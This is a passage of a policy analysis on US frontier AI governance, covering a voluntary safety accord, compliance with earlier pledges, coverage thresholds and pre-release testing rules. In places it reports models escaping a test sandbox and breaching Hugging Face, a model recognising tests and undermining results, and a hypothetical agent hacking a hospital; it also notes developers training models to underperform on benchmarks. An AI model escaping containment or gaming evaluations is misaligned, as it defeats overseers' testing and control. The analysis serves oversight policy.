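In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The standards are also "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own.

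Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have no deadline for repairing a control that an auditor finds broken, or for having the full set of controls in operation. A company could meet every existing deadline before its auditor had tested anything, by signing the audit contract on New Year's Eve and, a month later, adopting its own minimum standards and convening its board committee on the same day. A company that did none of this would face no set penalty.

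### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

The Biden White House used the same method long enough ago that we can now see the results. In July 2023 it obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Verge reported in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* that eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September. Apple followed in 2024. All of the Accord's six signatories except xAI are therefore making their second such pledge.

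The sixteen companies made eight promises. They would test models for dangerous abilities, using outside testers as well as their own, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, make it easy for outsiders to report faults, help users recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and could not do. The other two promises were to prioritise research on AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, though it's hard to imagine what would count as breaking the last one.

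*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. It counts only what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, which means the five that disclosed something averaged only about 54%. This is a serious weakness because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. An overall score can hide such a failure. If the eight promises counted equally, a company that kept seven perfectly and did nothing to guard its weights would still score 87.5%.

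The study probably understates what the companies did. A firm may guard its model weights well but not disclose how, because the details could help a thief. The scoring scheme would give that firm no credit. But the public could not tell it from a firm that had done nothing. The researchers concluded that companies making public commitments should also disclose how they meet them. That seems right, though for security measures a confidential report to the government could serve the same purpose.

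A harder problem is that the scores cannot show what the pledge achieved. Several of the companies already tested their models for dangerous abilities before July 2023. If a developer would have run these tests without the pledge, its high score is evidence of good practice, but not that the pledge worked. The same doubt applies to the Accord, whose signatories, Deutscher notes, had already adopted several of its practices.

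A company can keep every promise in a pledge and still be unsafe, because the pledge may have required too little. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, had a panel of experts grade seven developers on their safety practices in July 2025. OpenAI, which came top when Wang and her colleagues assessed whether companies had kept their 2023 promises, received a C. Anthropic had the best grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of future systems much more capable than today's.

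Another pledge suggests that commitments work better when they specify what companies must produce and by when. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. That is 60% of the twenty, far better than the score for securing weights, although writing a document is also much easier than defending a data centre against spies. The deadline also let anyone see who was late, such as xAI, which had published only a draft by then.

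Companies took advantage of loose wording in the commitments. In 2023 they had promised to publish reports on all "significant" new public releases that were more powerful than the models then available. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. Users could run the same model during those three weeks, but the commitments did not define a release, so nobody could prove a breach.

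### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

The best argument for a voluntary pledge is that it can take effect sooner than a law. The Accord's first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, while the 180-day deadlines for writing rules under the July FRONTIER Act would start only after the bill became law. If models are improving as quickly as the companies report, a modest safeguard in place this winter may prevent more harm than a strict one in 2028. This comparison somewhat overstates the Accord's advantage, because a company can hire an auditor quickly but may need longer to fix the problems the auditor finds.

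A pledge is also easy to revise. The clause on models that enter other systems was a response to incidents that companies had disclosed only weeks earlier. Congress can rarely amend a statute that fast, and a rule that specifies one kind of test can become useless when models change.

Officials also learn things in these meetings that they could not easily learn on their own. In December, for example, they discussed with the companies whether recent AI discoveries in cryptography endangered the codes that protect banks and government networks, and repeated the government's view that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Engineers may speak more freely when their answers cannot be used as evidence in a penalty case. But the companies' knowledge also gives them an advantage in negotiating the commitments. An executive can offer safeguards the company already has, and an official without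 technical staff may mistake them for concessions.

The missing penalties matter most when keeping a promise becomes expensive. Suppose an audit would delay a release by six weeks, and the company expects to earn $50 million a week from the new model. Waiting would delay $300 million in sales. If breaking the promise would bring only a few days of bad headlines, a company under pressure from a rival will be tempted to release the model before the audit is finished. Unless a law imposes a fine large enough to make early release more expensive than waiting, the company's incentive to keep its pledge depends on how much customers and staff care.

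A pledge to a president may also lose force when that president leaves office. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. No such federal regulations did, so the commitments still applied after January 2025, but the new administration had no interest in checking whether companies kept them. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them, and it may well have.

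The Accord depends on President Trump in the same way, both on his remaining in office and on his mood. He could dissolve the task force, forgive a favoured company's missed deadline, or punish a critic for a small lapse. A company cannot appeal these decisions because no rule governs them.

### A checklist for judging a pledge

Anyone handed a new pledge can test it with five questions.

1. **Duty:** What exactly must the company do, in words that would let a stranger tell whether it had?
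2. **Date:** When must it finish, as opposed to start?
3. **Evidence:** What will it produce to show that it has done so, and who will see it?
4. **Checker:** Who examines that evidence, and can the company replace them?
5. **Consequence:** What happens if it fails?

The table applies them to the Accord with the December dates included.

| Layer | Duty | Date | Evidence | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
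| Internal controls | Lists what to monitor, but no level of performance | Roadmap by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January; none for the full controls | An announced roadmap | Internal team and external auditor | None set |
| Internal team | Clear: check the controls and see that problems are fixed | 31 December to form it | Reports to the board committee | External auditor and board committee | None set |
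| External auditor | Clear on hiring, loose on what to examine | 31 December to hire; none to finish | Report to the board committee | Board committee | None set |
| Board committee | Clear: oversee the other layers and ensure repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January | None specified | Nobody named | None set |

The Accord is strongest in the duties it sets out and weakest in the consequences for failing to meet them. People at successively higher levels of each company check its compliance, along with one outside auditor whom the company hires. The task force's working group on the Accord, which Clayton runs with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, could add a check from outside the companies by asking to see the auditors' reports.

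The administration could repair much of this without Congress. For example, a better version of the external auditor commitment would have each company name its auditor publicly by 31 December and give the task force the auditor's findings by 30 April 2027. The findings would include figures, such as how many of 1,000 attempts to escape a test environment the controls stopped, and the company would publish the totals. If the findings were more than 30 days late, federal agencies would sign no new contracts for that company's models until they arrived. The government could probably impose this penalty under its existing power to choose suppliers, as long as the audit covered the models it was buying. The penalty would hurt a developer that sells a great deal to the government, but a company with no federal customers could ignore it.

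## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A company that falls outside a frontier AI law's definitions can legally skip the tests, reports and audits the law requires. *Beyond FLOPs* (Finn, 2026) describes which models to regulate as a threshold question behind every AI policy. Most US drafters first pick out models by the computing power used to train them, then use money to decide which of the companies behind those models owe the heavier duties.

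### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released in June, sets its coverage threshold at more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as President Biden's 2023 executive order. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, as does California's SB 53 (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports the same number in a bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and describes it as deliberately high, to exclude routine commercial AI.

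A developer can estimate its total by multiplying three numbers: six, the model's active parameters and the training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and many models use only some of them, the active ones, on each token. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word. The six stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out the adjustment. For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens:

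6 × 500 billion × 35 trillion = 1.05 × 10^26 operations

This model is 5% over the threshold. If the developer had stopped training at 33 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and the model would hardly have been worse. The bills make it harder to avoid coverage this way by also counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A developer that stopped early could use only about 10^24 operations for this later training before crossing the threshold.

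The advantage of compute is that a developer knows the figure before training starts, so deciding who is covered doesn't require arguing about test results. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The federal texts also apply only to "foundation models", which learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task. A model trained purely on genetic sequences would not be covered at any size, even if it could help someone design a virus.

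General models can fall below the threshold too. Suppose a second company pays for access to the large model above, has it write 10 trillion tokens of worked answers, and trains a model with 50 billion parameters on them, a technique called *distillation*. The training takes 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. Writing the answers takes the large model about 10^25 more. Even if a regulator counted those operations, the total would be only 13% of the threshold.

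A small model distilled from a larger one can keep much of its ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it solved 72.6%. If the original developer distills the model, the developer is still a covered company, but the small model is not a "frontier model", so the duties that apply to each frontier model don't apply to it. If a customer distills the model, neither the customer nor the small model is covered.

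A 2025 New York State Senate bill closed this gap by also covering any model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model". New York later amended the law, so a drafter borrowing the clause should check the current wording. The idea is sound, but a regulator would have to prove where a company's training data came from. The quoted wording would also cover a student's toy model, so the clause needs a size or capability test.

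A developer can also improve results after training by giving a model more computing time when it answers, and no bill counts that time as training. For example, training a model with 400 billion active parameters on the same 35 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold. An attacker needs only one success, and if this model breaks into a test network on 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real attempts by one model often fail for the same reason.

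### Revenue and research spending

A revenue test is easy to check and tends to pick out companies that can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure danger. The July FRONTIER Act therefore adds a test of spending on AI development, which better reflects what a company is trying to build.

| Text | Lowest tier | Higher tiers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI draft, June 2026 | Trained a model above 10^26 operations and had revenue over $50 million | "Large": over $500 million in revenue | Previous calendar year |
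| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trained a model above 10^26 operations | "Large": revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Previous 36 months, checked monthly |
| California's SB 53 | Trained a model above 10^26 operations | "Large": over $500 million in revenue | Previous calendar year |

The money tests include affiliates. In the FRONTIER Act, each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The two $50 million tests differ a good deal, because one covers three years and so averages less than $17 million a year.

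The June draft's revenue test would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, an essay on LessWrong, gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The July bill dropped revenue from the lowest tier, so such a laboratory would now have to meet basic transparency requirements and report incidents. A later essay, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, treats the problem as fixed and puts the number of companies in the top tier at roughly five.

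Under the bill, a laboratory that spent $12 billion in three years and earned $20 million would still be in the lowest tier, because each higher tier requires both revenue and spending. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but would put a company in the "very large" group if it met either test. That change seems right. It might cover a big retailer that had trained one frontier model as a side project, but the retailer could presumably afford an assessor.

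Spending is also harder to measure than revenue. The July bill counts spending "attributable" to developing, training, securing or evaluating AI. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has drafted a model statute that counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and development. If a company spent $2 billion on a data centre and used 45% of it for training and the rest to serve customers, $900 million would probably count under the July bill. Under Ball's wording, the company could argue that none of the spending counts.

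Ball's draft handles corporate groups better than the federal bills do. It treats two companies as affiliates if one "directly or indirectly" controls the other, and counts 25% of the votes as control. The federal bills define an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent company that owns a developer directly, so the parent's billions of dollars might not count. A judge might well reject that reading, but adding "directly" would remove the doubt.

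### Measured capability and designation

King's other proposal would cover a model that scores high enough on any one of several demanding benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update, even if the model falls below the compute threshold. This would cover the distilled model, and could cover the one that makes ten attempts if the testers also allow it ten. But someone has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the law applies. A developer could avoid coverage by not testing, by testing with weak tools, or by training the model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks. A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring a short screening test for every model above a much lower compute threshold, say 10^25, and using the score to determine which further duties apply.

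Under designation, an official decides which developers or models are covered. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, but also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. Designation lets an official respond to developments that no formula anticipated. But the official has to know that the model exists, and a well-connected company may persuade the official to exempt it. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had much the same effect as a designation without published criteria. A statute that allows designation should at least list the criteria, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal.

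President Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses the term "covered frontier model" for its voluntary reviews. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a framework in which certain frontier developers share models with the government before release for national security and cybersecurity assessments. A loose definition does limited harm there because developers may decline to take part. It would do far more harm if Congress used the same term in a mandatory program.

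The MONITOR Act would be such a scheme, so a company just inside its definition would have to wait for approval while a rival just outside could start selling. SAFE's boundary matters earlier in a model's development because, according to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally. The November revision of FRONTIER adds recursive self-improvement as a risk category, which makes a model's use in AI research matter more. A company working out whether the revision covers it should start from the November definitions, not the July figures in the table above.

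### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use its best model for months before anyone outside sees it, perhaps to write code for the next one. The July FRONTIER Act covers a company once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so it doesn't have to release anything to become a frontier developer. But the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Any duty that begins with deployment therefore misses a model that stays inside. The bill partly makes up for this by including internal use in its definition of catastrophic risk and in the safety frameworks it requires of large developers. (The section on testing deals with what a developer should have to do before using a model internally.)

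The definition of a foundation model has a subtler gap. It covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so a developer could argue that a model used only by its own researchers in one building is not covered. The argument might fail because the company's business crosses state lines. But the Supreme Court held in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001) that a statute with the words "in commerce" covers less than one with the words "affecting commerce". Changing "in" to "in or affecting" would close the gap.

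### Models with downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no order can recover the copies. Coverage therefore has to begin before publication. The Hawley-Blumenthal text in the U.S. Senate expressly counts an open-source release as deployment. The July FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying. It also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new risk assessment, so a developer that had already been selling access to a model could not rely on its old assessment when publishing the weights.

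Later changes are harder to cover. Suppose a start-up downloads the 1.05 × 10^26-operation model and spends 10^22 operations removing its safeguards. The result is probably still a frontier model, because the total includes the original training. But under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. The start-up used about a ten-thousandth of that, so it has no duties. The July bill's definition of a developer is less explicit but seems to lead to the same result.

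Requiring every hobbyist who adjusts a model to write a safety framework would be harsh. A narrower rule could cover anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a frontier model and distributes the result. Even that rule would do little about people who publish anonymously, so most of the responsibility has to fall on the original developer before it releases the weights.

### Foreign developers

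The United States fairly clearly has jurisdiction over a foreign company that sells access to its model to customers in the country. The July FRONTIER Act applies to an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", with no exception for foreign companies. It is less clear how the Act's spending test applies to them, because it counts amounts paid "in interstate or foreign commerce", and foreign commerce normally means commerce between the United States and another country. Salaries that a company in Hangzhou pays to engineers in Hangzhou may not qualify. A Chinese developer could then spend $3 billion on AI, have many American customers, and still fall short of the $1 billion needed to count as large.

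Enforcement is the bigger problem. A company that posts its weights online and has no staff, assets or bank account in the United States can ignore a fine. The government could still act against the American cloud companies that host the model and the businesses that build on it, but only if the law covers them. CSIS notes that SB 1047, California's failed predecessor to SB 53, would have put duties on computing providers as well as developers, while SB 53 covers only developers. A federal bill could require large American hosts to check that a foreign frontier model had gone through the same tests as a domestic one. Without such a requirement, the strictest rules would fall on the developers that are easiest to sue, and some of their customers would switch to untested models.

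### Small firms and ageing thresholds

Supporters of thresholds usually argue that they protect small firms. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte says FRONTIER concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models". If compliance cost $3 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a company with $6 million in sales but 0.05% of the revenue of one with $6 billion. A rule with no threshold could therefore leave the biggest developers with fewer competitors.

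This argument supports the compute test better than the revenue test. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, so a compute test alone would cover hardly any small firms. Adding a revenue test would mostly exempt well-funded laboratories that have not started selling products.

The reply is that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated quickly, in two ways. First, as chips get cheaper, ordinary companies cross the threshold. If a dollar bought ten times as many operations, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million, and the law might start to cover firms it was meant to spare. Second, better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the requirement halved each year, a dangerous ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 7.5 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the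 threshold. The New York text makes this second problem worse by covering only models whose training compute also costs more than $100 million. Every fall in the price of computing would remove some models from the law, including ones well above 10^26 operations.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for the decision. The official would have to set each threshold where it will cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account, but could only raise the thresholds, even if the evidence supported a lower figure. King would allow thresholds to be raised or lowered.

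Under the June draft, CAISI's director would have recommended each year from 2028 whether to update the main definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. California's Department of Technology likewise reviews SB 53's definitions so that "frontier developer" keeps referring to companies at the frontier. Recommendations are easy to ignore because a legislature still has to act on them. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises that SAFE will be "built to adapt", which will depend on whether its regulator can change a definition without going back to Congress.

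How quickly thresholds can be updated also matters. Under the July bill, a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after the final rule. If a breakthrough came just after one review, the official waited two years for the next, and the rulemaking took a year, the new threshold would take effect three and a half years after the breakthrough. The official could start sooner, but busy offices often wait until a deadline is near. Congress could allow a specific model to be covered temporarily during the rulemaking, with that coverage expiring after a year unless the final rule confirms it. To protect small firms if the compute threshold is lowered, Congress could keep the revenue and spending tests for expensive duties such as audits, and require only a short report from other developers above the threshold.

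## Requiring tests before a model is used

The most direct way a law can prevent harm from the models it covers is to require testing before anyone relies on them. Its drafters must decide which dangers to test for, when to test, who does the testing, how much access testers get to the system, and what happens after a bad result. The federal government has so far answered these questions only for a voluntary review, and it keeps most of the answers secret.

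### The choices in a testing duty

Different dangers need different tests. In a capability test, a model might try to break into a well-defended practice network. A behaviour test might give an AI agent an ordinary office task and check whether it stays within its permissions. In a safeguard test, people or other models try to trick the model into doing something it should refuse. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of how the model will do on the others.

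A law that requires a safeguard test should say how many attempts the testers have to make, because a safeguard that stops nearly every attack can still fail when an attacker keeps trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. An earlier model resisted 96.23%. Even at the higher rate, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts could expect about two successes.

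Most proposals would require testing just before public release. By then a developer's staff may have used the model for months, and it may already have done damage. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July were still in testing when they escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, so a test just before release would have come too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in a letter on 16 September for independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment.

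Testing before internal use is practical, because OpenAI now does it. After the Hugging Face breach, the company introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. A model that passes then goes through a period of restricted use before most staff can run it as a coding agent. Full tests during training would be harder to schedule. Policymakers could instead require short tests at set points during training, and a full test whenever a score jumps.

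Developers should also have to retest a model when they give it new tools or more independence, even if its weights have not changed. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and by 29 September had added "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A regulator who saw only tests of how Astra answers questions would learn little about an agent that works for days with access to someone's email.

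The tester can be the developer, a private assessor (discussed in the section on outside auditors) or the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for private assessors, notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a testing requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to run the tests. If five developers each finished six models a year, and each test occupied ten people for four weeks, testing would take 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 26 full-time testers. Testing every model before internal use as well would double that. This is a small number of staff for a government, but the skills are scarce. The administration's Tech Force, a programme launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent, had hired only ten people by late May, according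 to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

Testers also need more access than a customer gets. If they can use only the public chat window, they may conclude that the model can't do something when it is only refusing to. They need the tools an attacker would have, the model's *chain of thought* (the working text it produces before it answers), and a version of the model without the outer safeguards.

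A bad result can lead to a published warning, a repair and a second test, a restricted release, or a refusal of permission to release. The law also has to deal with unclear results. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its own safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed development, expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A statute could require similar caution from every developer when results are unclear. Otherwise a company could benefit from running tests too weak to give a clear answer.

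### The executive order of June 2026

The government was already testing models by agreement when the order was signed. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving CAISI early access to their models since 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Mythos announcement in April had led some officials to want more than these agreements. Kevin Hassett, who runs the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security.

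The White House drafted a milder order that would have let developers give the government up to 90 days of early access to their most capable models. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, objected that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. President Trump cancelled the signing ceremony planned for 21 May and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

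Twelve days later he signed a version without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls it nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. BGR Group found two notable changes in the part on frontier models: the 90 days became 30, and the Commerce Secretary gained a consulting role.

The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in two steps. First, agencies build classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model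 early.

The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners. News reports generally described them as a period before public release, but the public launch can come considerably later. Under another clause of the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. This denies agencies a new power under the section but leaves their existing powers, including export controls, unchanged. The clause is therefore narrower than the ban on such requirements that Defense One reported.

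The tests cover only hacking, so a model could complete the review without anyone checking whether it could help someone design a biological virus or tends to resist shutdown.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. In *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called it "a step in the right direction" but worried that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the controls to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, and found no formal test or agreed threshold behind the decision.

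The agencies finished the detailed framework by their deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House declined to show it to anyone outside the process. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, security and the choice of trusted partners. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefings would have to decide whether to join a process it had not seen. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order.

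On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included groups that rarely agree, such as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer advocates at Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest developers disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories, and that Congress needs to see it before writing a law on the same subject.

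There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer that had seen them could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the procedure. Publishing who makes the decision, how long they have and how a company can object would not help a hacker. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

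### Whether companies now wait for clearance

OpenAI has delayed a broad launch at least once. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for the change. He had told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in McNeal's (2026) *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

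The wait lasted only 12 days, but it went further than the order, which provides for early government access and help in choosing partners. The order gives officials no say over when the public can use a model. Sacks's prediction had largely come true within six weeks of the signing, although the export controls on Anthropic probably contributed as much as the review.

Astra is a less clear case, because outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI needed the government's approval to launch it. OpenAI submitted the model for government review before the September launch, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with officials. He declined to describe that process when Fortune (2026) asked. OpenAI had already slowed the release because of its own test results. It then gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access within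 days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues go further and write that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The GPT-5.6 case supports a slightly weaker claim, that a leading developer will wait when the government asks it to. It is harder to establish whether every developer now seeks approval for every major model, because the government does not publish its decisions. The difference may not matter much to a company planning a launch, because in either case it has to leave time in case the government asks it to wait, and it can't find out in advance what would prompt that request.

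Opponents of a mandatory test worry about this kind of discretion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for a later administration. It prefers a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which laboratories would voluntarily share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The danger is real, but it remains under a voluntary system, as the GPT-5.6 case showed. A statute could at least limit officials' discretion with published criteria and a deadline for each decision. Just Security considers the order a good foundation for such a law because it creates a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, but regrets that the administration would not make the review binding.

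### The testing clauses in Congress

SAFE would require the earliest and most demanding tests. Government evaluators would test models against government standards both before internal use and before release. The bill's limits on how fast models gain capabilities would also require repeated measurement during development.

MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. MONITOR would require approval before release, so a company could not offer a model to customers until it passed the test. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a developer would describe its tests in its own safety framework and a verifier would check the developer's practices, but the verifier would have no federal standard to compare the model with.

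An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Biometric Update reported that developers above the compute threshold would have to take part before putting their models on the market. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, which is more access than CAISI gets under its agreements. The tests would cover loss of control and models that scheme against their operators, as well as hacking and weapons.

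A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would face a civil penalty of at least $1 million a day. For a company that earns $50 million a week from a new model, the minimum penalty would be about a seventh of its daily sales, so the ban on deployment matters more than the fine. But the bill does not require a model to achieve any particular result, so a company could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model. The senators seem to have seen the programme partly as a way for Congress to learn what permanent rules it needs.

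Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on the bill in September 2026 and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

### One model on a calendar

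Suppose a model called Kestrel finishes training on 1 February 2029, late enough for SAFE to have taken full effect if it became law in early 2027. The developer wants its staff to start using Kestrel the next day, a few trusted partners on 1 April, and the public on 1 May. Assume that a full outside test takes 28 days, that the developer schedules each test as late as the rule allows, and that only one of the rules is in force at a time.

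| Rule | First outside test | Staff use begins | Public release after a clean test | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | 2 March, if the developer agrees; hacking only | 2 February | 1 May | Officials can ask the developer to wait |
| FRONTIER, November revision | Depends on the developer's framework and its verifier | 2 February | 1 May | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it |
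| MONITOR | 3 April, before release | 2 February | 1 May, if approval comes at once | No release without approval |
| SAFE | 1 February, before internal use | 1 March | 1 May, after a second test | The government can keep the model off the market |
| Risk Evaluation Act | 3 April, before release | 2 February | 1 May | Release can go ahead, because the developer took part |

Suppose that on 20 February an agent running on Kestrel breaks out of the developer's network and into a hospital's. Under SAFE, evaluators would still have been testing the model, and staff would not yet have been using it. Under the other rules, Kestrel would have been in use for 18 days, possibly without any outsider having examined it. SAFE would delay the developer's internal use by four weeks. That delay is serious if the model would have sped up the company's research, but small compared with a break-in at a hospital.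 The evaluators would also need a secure place to test, because the July breach began in a test environment.

MONITOR's dates depend heavily on the regulator. If the test ended on 1 May and the regulator took three more weeks to decide, Kestrel would reach the public on 22 May, and the developer would lose $150 million in sales, at $50 million a week. The developer could avoid most of that loss by applying in February, when the model was ready. A licensing law should therefore let testing start early and give the regulator a deadline.

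The same calendar shows why companies disliked the 90-day draft. To give the government 90 days before the partner release on 1 April, the developer would have had to hand over Kestrel on 1 January, a month before training ended. Waiting until training ended would have delayed the partner release to 2 May.

### Why a passed test can mislead

Testers can miss a model's abilities if they don't try hard enough to find them. Evaluators call this effort *elicitation*, which means giving a model the tools, instructions, time and repeated attempts it needs to show its full ability. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability. By 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the critical threshold when it had "the right tools and access". Some of the change may reflect further development of the model, but a regulator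 who had stopped testing in early August would have recorded a less alarming result.

Simple mistakes can also make test scores wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. By then the model had been on the market for almost three weeks. A testing rule should require testers to record the tools they used, the number of attempts and the time they allowed, so that others can repeat the test and judge whether a low score is meaningful.

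Models can also recognise that they are in a test. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasoned in its chain of thought about how it would be graded or monitored, and sometimes acted on that reasoning in a way that undermined the result. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result does not show how it will behave with a customer. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

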